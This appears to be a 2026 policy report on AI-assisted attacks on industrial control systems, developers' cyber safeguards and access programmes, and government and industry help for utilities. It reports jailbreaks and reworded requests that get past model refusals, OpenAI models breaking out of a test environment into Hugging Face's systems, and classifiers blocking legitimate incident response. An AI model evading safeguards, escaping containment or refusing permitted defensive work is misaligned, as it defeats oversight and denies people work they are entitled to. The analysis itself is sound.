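The public sources don't describe the individual plant. A script may find the number 42 in a certain memory location, but an intruder can't learn from the manufacturer's manual whether that is a water level, a temperature or an unused counter. An intruder can find out by watching the value for days or by stealing the plant's own files. The agencies report that the intruders spend a lot of effort on reading, perhaps for this reason.

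### The recommended defences

The agencies recommend several defences, which remove different parts of the problem.

| Defence | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of controllers and connections | Equipment and modems that nobody knows about | Every weakness the inventory reveals |
| Disconnection from the internet | The direct route for all outsiders | Routes through the office network or a contractor |
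| Access control | Reading and changing values without permission | Stolen passwords and hijacked engineering computers |
| Updates | Known flaws, including ones that bypass a password | Unknown flaws and unsafe settings |
| Monitoring | Some of the time an intruder has before anyone notices | The weakness itself |

An inventory should record each controller's firmware, the computers that can program it and any connection to an outside network. The agencies single out owners who rely on contractors, because these owners may not realise that their systems are exposed. Brian Proctor, who heads Frenos, told Greig that this is true of most owners. The agencies don't say that it applies to most owners, but a company should still ask its contractors what they have installed and check its mobile bills for lines that nobody recognises.

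Modat describes disconnection as the agencies' first recommendation, but the agencies list it third, after the inventory and updates. Owners should usually disconnect before they update, because they can unplug a modem today but may have to wait for the next maintenance shutdown to install new firmware. Disconnection also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. If staff still need remote access, they can connect through a separate gateway that requires a second login factor. If the office only needs readings from the plant, a one-way gateway can send them out without letting commands in.

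Access control protects a controller from an intruder who is already inside the network. The controllers in PLCBench had no such protection, and an attacker that managed to read one almost always went on to change it. The agencies advise owners to set passwords on their controllers, protect the controllers' memory against changes and allow connections only from approved engineering computers.

Monitoring should cover connections from unfamiliar computers, activity outside maintenance hours and changes without a work order. A tool disguised as monitoring software is harder to catch because a technician may assume that a colleague installed it. A list of approved programs on each engineering computer helps technicians identify it. But sensors inside the plant network may not detect traffic that reaches a controller through its own modem, so monitoring can't make up for a poor inventory.

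The agencies also advise comparing the program running in each controller with a trusted copy, which would reveal changes an intruder had made. Owners need the same copy to restore a controller they have lost. The July attacks locked operators out, so a utility should also practise running its pumps by hand.

### What Forescout's researchers did with Claude

Forescout tested whether Claude could adapt an exploit for one controller to a similar model, both made by the German company WAGO. This was a harder task than communicating with an open controller. Forescout's researchers had written the original exploit, which used a vulnerability publicly known since 2021 to run a program of the attacker's choice on the controller without a password. Claude had this exploit, the second model's firmware and a real device to test on, but not the source code.

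Claude Sonnet 4.6 first pointed to a different fault, which may be a new vulnerability. In later sessions it found the known flaw and crashed the controller, but couldn't take control of it. The model pursued false leads and filled several sessions without finding out why its attempts failed. The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could keep much more of the work in context.

A researcher had to steer Claude away from dead ends, supply analysis of the firmware and show it which part of the program to focus on. The researchers also told Claude to ask for help when it was unsure. With this guidance, Claude worked out why its attempts were failing and got its own code to run on the controller. It then wrote two working variants in 12 minutes, both of which only made the controller send a harmless message.

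The final stage cost $535.74 in tokens and took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days. That is about $63 an hour, not counting the researcher's pay or the earlier sessions. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could probably have adapted the exploit faster and for less money without AI. Nobody tested this, but the concession is convincing because it weakens the company's own warning.

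### How the controller was destroyed

After this success, the researchers asked Claude to turn the small test program into one that would let them control the device remotely. Claude tried increasingly complex versions. One of them wrote to a part of memory that holds permanent data, and the controller never worked again.

Claude was following the researchers' instructions and was not trying to break anything. On an office computer, a faulty program usually crashes and the user restarts it, and the operating system keeps most programs away from the hardware. This controller had much weaker barriers. No diagnostic tool was attached, so neither Claude nor the researchers could see exactly what each attempt was doing to the controller's memory.

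Forescout considers an authorised agent making a mistake a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. For example, an owner might ask an agent to check whether a known flaw affects the plant's controllers. If the agent can run its own tests on live equipment, one bad guess could stop a pump, and a replacement for an old controller may take weeks to arrive. An agent that only reads firmware files and manuals can't do this damage, and tests that need a device can use a spare controller.

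Attackers can make the same mistake. Someone who only wants to explore a plant may run an AI-written script without understanding it and freeze or ruin a controller, so reconnaissance can do damage even if the agencies are right about its purpose. The crashes may also alert defenders. Forescout advises owners to treat repeated crashes, which a maintenance team might otherwise blame on old equipment, as a possible sign of an attack.

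### How much skill an attack still takes

The agencies and Forescout can both be right because they describe different tasks. The intruders in the Siemens warning can communicate with exposed controllers through published libraries, and a model can write such scripts for someone who has never programmed a controller. Forescout's researchers had to get a closed device to run foreign code, which took an expert even with a model's help. The agencies use "exploitation scripts" for everything from reading a value to exploiting a vulnerability, so their claim of a dramatic reduction is much better supported for simple scripts than for difficult ones.

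A working script also isn't enough to cause a specific kind of harm. ZionSiphon's author apparently used a model to write malware meant to set dangerous chlorine levels, but Dragos found that it would have failed even with its most obvious error fixed. The author would have needed months to learn about desalination and the particular plant. A person without that knowledge can't tell which of a model's guesses are wrong. Proctor, by contrast, says the second half of such an operation "is cheap once the first half is done". That may be true of locking operators out, as the July attackers did, but in PLCBench, changes the controller accepted often failed to produce the intended physical effect.

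Forescout's result is already dated because Anthropic has released much stronger models since Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.8 at turning Firefox patches into exploits. The comparison is imperfect because Firefox's code is public, but a current model would probably need less help with the WAGO controller.

The amount of human help matters more than the price of tokens. If an expert working with an AI model needs three days to adapt an exploit to each of 20 types of controller, the whole job takes 60 working days, or about three months. If the AI could make each adaptation alone in nine hours, 20 copies could finish on the same day for about $11,000 at Forescout's token cost. The attacker would still need 20 devices to test on and would probably ruin some of them.

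Forescout has changed its advice because of this trend. When it published earlier research on such attacks, including one that could override the safety system of a movable bridge, it told most organisations not to make them a high priority. It now warns owners not to dismiss a vulnerability because it looks hard to exploit, and recommends ranking each one by who can reach the device and what would happen to the process if the device failed.

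## Who may use the strongest models, and for which requests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict what their strongest models will do in cyber security and who may ask for it. They want to deny intruders the kind of help that Claude gave at Monterrey while still helping defenders. This is difficult because both groups often make the same request.

### Safeguards in and around the model

The companies use five kinds of safeguard, in different combinations. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and can block them. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns over a longer period. Identity checks establish who a user is, and trusted-access programmes relax some of the other safeguards for verified defenders.

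| Safeguard | What the developer needs to know | Whom it may wrongly stop | Whom it may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | What the request would achieve | A tester who has the owner's permission | Someone who disguises the request |
| Classifiers | The same, judged from the request and the answer | An investigator whose evidence contains attack commands | Someone who splits a task into harmless-looking parts |
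| Account monitoring | What the account has done over days or weeks | A tester whose authorised work resembles an intrusion | An intruder who finishes before anyone reviews the account |
| Identity checks | Who the user is | Someone without an accepted document | A real person with bad intentions |
| Trusted access | The user's employer, work and security controls | A small firm without public credentials | A dishonest employee of an approved organisation |

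The first two safeguards overlap. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fulfilled 1.5% of a set of requests about advanced attack techniques with every safeguard on, and 2.0% when OpenAI removed the outer layer of screening for approved users. The model's own training was therefore enough to stop nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, fulfilled 95.0%.

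The test used high-risk requests, so it doesn't show how often the models refuse everyday security work. OpenAI concedes that its screening can block legitimate defence. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models in general were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a first check looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and a classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. If the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. SecurityWeek reports that this did not happen in at least 95% of early sessions. Most of those users were probably not doing security work, so the figure is weak evidence of how often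 defenders are blocked.

Anthropic has published a list of what these classifiers should block. They should always block sabotage of physical processes such as power and water supply, and should block security tests of industrial control systems until the company has better ways to limit such work to trusted users. They should allow cloud administration, log analysis and incident response.

The classifiers also block some requests of the permitted kinds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss more of the disguised ones. The company calls this a "safety margin".

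A classifier with a wide safety margin blocks some harmless requests in order to catch more malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that users send a million security requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. If the classifier stops 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones, it blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks come from legitimate users. With a smaller margin, it might stop only 1% of the harmless requests, or 9,990, but catch only 90% of the malicious ones. It would then block about 40,000 fewer harmless requests a day but let through 100 malicious ones instead of 10.

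In June 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether to block a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, even if that meant blocking more harmless requests. Amazon researchers had used the jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The security benefit was probably small, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

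Account monitoring can reveal a purpose that no single request shows. It requires records, so Anthropic makes most members of its access programme agree to let it retain their data. People review the requests that an automatic system flags. But monitoring can be slow to stop misuse, as the late bans in the Mexican campaign showed.

### How the companies verify defenders

OpenAI started its programme, now called Daybreak, in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's fairly open approach with that of Anthropic, which at first gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The two approaches have since become more alike, and both companies now accept individuals.

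Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and is open only to organisations. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target.

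Individuals can join only the first tier. They must show a government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says this tier also suits most infrastructure operators. For the second tier, a company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can check a tester's certificates, but it largely has to trust the company's word about these approvals. No tier permits physical damage, and the safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

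OpenAI's access programme has two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced research and testing. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red to get fewer from the stronger GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, verify their identity and log in with a hardware security key, a small device that stops anyone logging in with a stolen password alone. The programme excludes people under 18 and isn't available in every region. OpenAI removed some Blue users' access because of a fault in its own verification process and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them.

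Google's programme is for organisations, and it checks each applicant's security history and ethical record, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Members may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use the model, and may not share or resell it. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners at the September launch. Google gives priority to governments, infrastructure operators and makers of widely used technology. In November it offered early access to Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*.

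These checks establish who someone is more reliably than what they are allowed to do, so a certified tester can still attack a company that never hired them. Some facts about identity are also hard to verify quickly. When a government order in June barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

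Small utilities may find the programmes hardest to use, although they have much to lose. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers. In his testimony to the US Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he says that skilled attackers may have ignored small water, energy and health-care operators because they weren't worth the effort. Automation reduces the effort needed to attack them.

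A utility with one IT worker may need an outside firm to test its systems. Under Anthropic's rules, that firm must qualify and then get separate approval to work for clients. Firms without recognised credentials need a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company may turn down organisations in countries where the authorities could compel access, and that it is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Each rule has a sensible reason, but some honest defenders will not qualify.

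### When the owner and the thief ask the same thing

Suppose a user gives a model the login for a cloud account and asks which permissions are excessive. A working login shows that the user can enter the account but not that he is entitled to. If the model asks about his purpose, a thief will give the same answer as the owner. The Monterrey attacker, for example, claimed to be doing authorised research.

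Refusing everyone would mainly hurt owners, since a thief can run a conventional permission checker instead, but answering everyone would show some thieves which permissions are most worth using. Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly could not tell owners from thieves, because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

Anthropic already asks applicants who use its models through a cloud provider to prove that they administer the cloud account. A developer could require the same proof for any account that a user wants to examine. This would stop a thief who had an ordinary employee's password, but not one who had stolen an administrator's. It would also inconvenience outside auditors, who often have permission to read the settings but not to change them.

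### Judging a request by what the answer adds

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose disregarding what users say about their intentions when deciding whether a model should refuse a request. They found that three leading models refused to collect likely password files from a cloud account and erase the logs, but carried out the same task when the request was introduced differently. Anyone could therefore have avoided the refusal by leaving out the incriminating words.

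They would instead rate each request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The table rates two harmless requests from the paper. In the first, a user attaches a file of cloud permissions and asks for a stricter version. In the second, a user asks for a scan of private code for common types of vulnerability. Linder and colleagues supply some of the ratings, and those marked "est." are estimates based on their definitions.

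| Property | Tightening a permissions file | Scanning private code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an attack performed | Almost none (est.) | Minimal |
| Possible harm | Negligible | Low (est.) |
| Expertise supplied | One to three years' experience (est.) | One to three years' experience (est.) |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate (est.) | Significant (est.) |
| Frequency among legitimate users | Occasional | Quite common |

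Given these ratings, even the strictest policy in the paper would allow both requests, since it requires only low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The rating rises if the user who requests the code scan also asks for a working exploit, because the model would then do the main technical work of an attack. It rises again if the user asks the model to find targets and attack them. The user's explanation does not affect the rating in any of these cases.

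The reasoning behind such a policy can be put as a simple rule. Let *q* be the share of people making a request who are malicious, *B* the benefit of answering a legitimate user, and *H* the added harm of answering a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*.

If *H* is 50 times *B*, the developer should answer only if *q* is below 1/51, or about 2%. The content of a request helps the developer estimate *B* and *H*, and identity checks reduce *q*. A developer could therefore reasonably refuse a request from anonymous users if 5% of them are malicious, but fulfil the same request for verified users if only 0.1% are. Linder and colleagues also suggest combining their ratings with different levels of access.

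An intruder can split an attack into small requests that each deserve a low rating. The paper acknowledges this as a serious limit. Experts also disagree about ratings, especially about how common a request is. A developer would need an automatic system to rate millions of requests, and jailbreaks could mislead it.

The "negligible" harm rating in the cloud example is a little too generous, because a list of permissions to remove could also show an attacker which ones are worth stealing. A similar request in the paper includes the account's credentials and asks for a script to find misconfigurations. One of the paper's example policies would allow this request and another would refuse it. The ratings make the choice clearer, but the developer still has to decide how much risk to accept.

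Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 already use part of this idea. The company aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow many searches for vulnerabilities that those models can find. So what counts as dangerous help changes as other models improve.

### Why Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained many real attack commands. Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial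 models as Claude Opus and Fable.

Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside Hugging Face.

Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the uses that Fable's classifiers should allow, so these blocks were false alarms by the company's own standard. They also show how a content-based policy can go wrong. The logs were full of dangerous text, but explaining what the intruders had done would have added little to anyone's ability to attack. A classifier has to assess the effect of the answer as well as the material a user submits.

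Defense Access now covers incident response, but two days is a long wait during an intrusion, so organisations should apply before an incident and test the model on old logs. Those that can't send stolen credentials to an outside company also need a model they can run themselves. They should set it up in advance, because few utilities could do so during an emergency as Hugging Face did.

### What a randomised trial found

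Restrictions make sense only if access to a model helps attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues tested whether it does in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, done at AISI's request. They gave 157 people simulated attacks to carry out between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

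AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices benefited most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and keep going more than it helped with every step.

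The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit for novices, because a result that isn't statistically significant may still reflect a real effect. If two groups of 40 people have the same true success rate of 30%, chance alone will produce a gap of 20 points or more about once in 20 trials.

Refusals slowed some participants down. Half of those using AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of that group, or one in five AI users, needed three or more follow-up requests.

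The trial is weak evidence about current models. It ended before Mythos Preview, which completed a long simulated intrusion by itself. When an agent can carry out most of the steps, the skill of the person who starts it matters less. The trial also did not test experienced intruders moving into an unfamiliar field, as happened at Monterrey.

### How long a restriction can last

A developer can block requests, monitor accounts and ban users only while it controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run a private copy, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse requests. AISI encountered few refusals when it tested open-weight models in mid-2026, and got past those by repeating the request.

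AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber security, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026. On simulated networks, it matched one from November 2025, though this comparison is based on fewer tests. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

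If the lag did hold, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. Restricted release gives defenders that time to prepare, but only those who get access early can use all of it. Suppose an open-weight model catches up after five and a half months, and an organisation needs one month to find its flaws and three to repair them. It finishes about six weeks before the open-weight model appears if it has access from the first day, but about six weeks after if it has to wait three months for access.

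Defenders' head start over the public can be much shorter than the lag. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported on Google's limited release in late October. By 10 November, Google had opened the model to paying developers and businesses, according to *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026). Two weeks is enough to search important code, but rarely enough to repair it and update everything that uses it. Safeguards on the public version can extend the head start, as long as they work.

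Restricting access to the strongest models may also slow the progress of open-weight models. Meserole describes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so gives it the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation is harder if few people can query the stronger model. Meserole's organisation represents the companies that sell such models, so it has an interest in the argument, but the mechanism is plausible.

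The same open-weight models also help defenders whom the programmes exclude, as Hugging Face found. A small utility without access to the strongest closed models can use an open-weight model to review its own configurations at a modest price. According to AISI, a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

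## What governments and infrastructure operators are doing

Until mid-2026, AI developers largely decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. The US government began to intervene in June, and the European Commission gained the power to do so in August. Restricting a model can hinder many intruders at once, but it does not secure an exposed controller, so other programmes work on the infrastructure itself, mostly at small water and power companies.

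### The US executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order gives security agencies a role in the release of the strongest models, although it begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The National Security Agency (NSA) has to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the NSA's director has the final say on which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, the developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. A rejected draft from May would have allowed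 90 days. The developer and the government choose the partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the 30 days as a review before public release. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, reads the order as also referring to release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. If a developer gave a model to the government on 1 March, to trusted partners on 31 March and to the public on 1 May, the partners would have a month to search their own systems for weaknesses before the public release.

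A month is too short to repair a plant that installs firmware once a year, so the choice of partners matters. A controller manufacturer could use the time to prepare fixes for thousands of plants, while a utility with one IT worker might barely get started. The framework can't help with models that developers don't submit or with open-weight models from abroad, and it doesn't govern what people ask a model once they have access.

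Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the framework has the right structure but should be mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the framework rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Making it mandatory by executive decision would worsen the problem Heath describes. A law passed by Congress, with published criteria and a right of appeal, could meet both writers' objections, though it would take much longer than an executive order.

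The agencies had to design the framework by 1 August, but the government still had not published it in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covers or whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The British government's AISI has run many of the most informative tests of AI cyber capabilities, so a ban on sharing would deprive other countries' utilities of early warnings. An intruder could learn what to try from the test questions, which is a good reason to keep them secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for taking part.

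### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The government also showed that it could act without a developer's consent. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, and they can also cover giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so nobody had access until it restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, although a clause in the order disclaims one.

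The main argument for such a power is speed. If a new model could take over a common type of controller, a few weeks' delay would give owners time to disconnect theirs. The government didn't have to wait for Congress or for Anthropic to agree.

But the withdrawal also stopped defenders, including any who were partway through searching their own code, and an intruder could switch to another model. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. A restriction on foreigners leaves out American criminals while covering a German engineer at Siemens, whose controllers US agencies were trying to protect two months later.

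By the end of June, amid the uncertainty, some in the industry wanted a return to the previous administration's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

Export controls are much weaker against open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work only at certain points. Other regulation would also be difficult. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government with only limited ways to regulate these models. An American rule also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model like GLM-5.2 in China.

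### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

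The strictest duties fall on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply, lists large cyber attacks on critical infrastructure among the risks to assess. The Commission could therefore ask a developer how well its model finds a route from an office network to a control system, and what stops customers from using it to do so.

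The Commission had some access before these powers took effect. PPC Land reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

The Act is more predictable than the American withdrawal because developers know their duties in advance and can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. It also covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, including open-weight models with systemic risk. But a thorough evaluation may take longer than the few weeks between one leading model and the next. Withdrawing a model from the EU market can't erase copies that people have already downloaded or stop an intruder outside Europe from using it. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when AI agents have sometimes broken out of test environments.

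### Why small utilities lag

More than 97% of American water, wastewater, electricity and gas utilities have annual revenue below $100 million, according to Accenture. That is over 50,000 organisations, and many have little money, too few staff and old equipment.

A hypothetical water system with 1,000 customers who each pay $50 a month takes in $600,000 a year. A security specialist who costs $120,000 would use up a fifth of that before the utility bought any equipment. The alternative is to give the job to someone who already runs the pumps. In *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale*, submitted to the US Congress, Tisdale (2026) describes the shortage of workers as the security problem itself and says that federal programmes are failing rural water systems.

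Updates would remain difficult for small utilities even with more money and staff. A large city can take one treatment line out of service while the others keep running. A town with a single line has to store enough water beforehand, finish the update before the tanks run low, and be able to restore the old firmware if the new version fails. A cautious operator may reasonably leave a known flaw unpatched rather than risk interrupting the water supply.

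Regulation has done little to change this in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cyber security measures from water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court (Sabin, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, 2026). The Trump administration has also reduced federal help by cutting CISA's funding and staff, and has proposed further cuts (Axios, *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026). The EU's NIS2 directive sets binding security rules for energy and water companies, but mostly excludes small firms, which need the most help.

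### Help for utilities in autumn 2026

The June order also directs federal agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes a voluntary clearinghouse meant to coordinate finding vulnerabilities, checking the findings and distributing patches. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle, according to S&P Global. A clearinghouse could reduce duplicate reports, which have wasted maintainers' time in Project Glasswing. But someone still has to install the patches, and the order's only funding provision is a review of whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

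Several programmes offer more direct help.

| Programme | Start in 2026 | What it offers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | August | Free monitoring and help after an intrusion | Nearly 100 utilities had made contact by November |
| Project Watershed 250 | 31 August | Six months of free tools and testing | Open to utilities across Texas |
| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | 8 October | Models, engineers and threat research | 11 partner companies and their customers |
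| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | 20 October | Free software, equipment, installation and training | About $10 million for up to 500 utilities |

Project Watershed 250 is the White House's cybersecurity pilot for water systems. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot* announced Texas as the first state to take part. The White House had been developing the pilot for months, so it was not simply a reaction to the summer's attacks on water utilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). GovTech's *Texas Cyber Command Joins Federal Water Sector Cybersecurity Pilot* lists Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Dragos among the participating companies, which offer commercial security tools, authorised break-in tests and AI-assisted defence.

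The pilot is mainly for small and rural systems among the more than 7,000 public water systems in Texas, and the government intends to copy it in other states, according to Kurrant's *Texas And White House Launch Free Cyber Defense Pilot*. Six months is a short time to help so many systems. On 17 November, 11 weeks after the launch, the security company Claroty announced that it was in the first group of partners that would offer services (Sovada, 2026, *Claroty Public Sector, LLC Services Available Through Project Watershed 250*). The pilot should end around the end of February 2027, so it is too early to judge. The most useful result would be the number of exposed controllers that utilities have disconnected or protected, because the number of participants would be a poor measure of security.

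Anthropic's programme works through companies that already protect infrastructure, such as Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation, rather than with individual utilities. It gives these companies models and on-site engineers, and the companies use them to find and fix weaknesses for their customers. They know the equipment and when it can safely stop, which a language model can't learn from source code. Anthropic admits that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*). Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn which methods work.

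Anthropic (2026) also concedes that Project Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The new programme could help if the engineers spend their time on repairs. But Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it is unclear how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting service, or who will pay for the computing.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer help to local governments. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes up to $15 million in credits for using Claude, with a limit of $100,000 for each smaller government, which would cover 150 of them at that limit. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Daybreak for America gives local governments, water systems and electricity providers access to its models, and includes a pilot to train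 state and local staff. The training may help small organisations more than the access, since credits can't pay for replacing old controllers.

The consulting company Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, set up the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation. Participants get Dragos software that identifies the devices on their networks and the weaknesses in them. They also get the equipment to run it, installation help from Accenture, and SANS training. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that participation has no time limit and that no government is involved.

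The $10 million includes services as well as cash and comes to about $20,000 per utility. The 500 places cover roughly 1% of the 50,000 organisations that qualify, and helping all of them at the same rate would cost $1 billion. Dragos also gains users for its product, and a utility that relied on it would be in a weak position if the free offer ended. Still, a utility with no list of its equipment is better off with this help than without it.

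Such help is spreading slowly, as the Water Watch Center shows. The National Rural Water Association runs the center with the volunteer project DEF CON Franklin. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026) reports that the first utilities are already under round-the-clock monitoring. About 91% of the country's roughly 50,000 community drinking water systems serve small and rural communities, and the 100 or so utilities that have contacted the center are about 0.2% of those systems. Monitoring by outside specialists suits utilities that can't staff a night shift. *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) reports that the project depends on charitable grants and that its founder says the federal government must ultimately step in.

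### Keeping services running after a breach

Some utilities will suffer intrusions whatever help they get. On 17 November 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration based on four discussions with nearly 70 participants. It argues that American policy on AI security should make it a central aim to keep essential services running during and after an attack. The other recommendations concern basic security and the use of AI to defend industrial systems.

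The coalition represents companies that sell security for industrial plants. Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded it in 2022. Its members would profit from much of what it recommends, including more money for poorly funded utilities and protection for equipment that owners can't update. The case for keeping services running is less self-interested, because keeping them running also requires things most of these companies don't sell, such as staff who can operate pumps by hand.

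Being able to restore service quickly can be worth more than extra prevention. For example, if a hypothetical water company has a 10% chance each year of an intrusion that would stop its supply for ten days, it loses an average of one day of service a year. Security measures that halve the chance reduce the average loss to half a day. If staff can instead restore the supply by hand within a day, the average loss falls to at most a tenth of a day, even though intrusions are as frequent as before.

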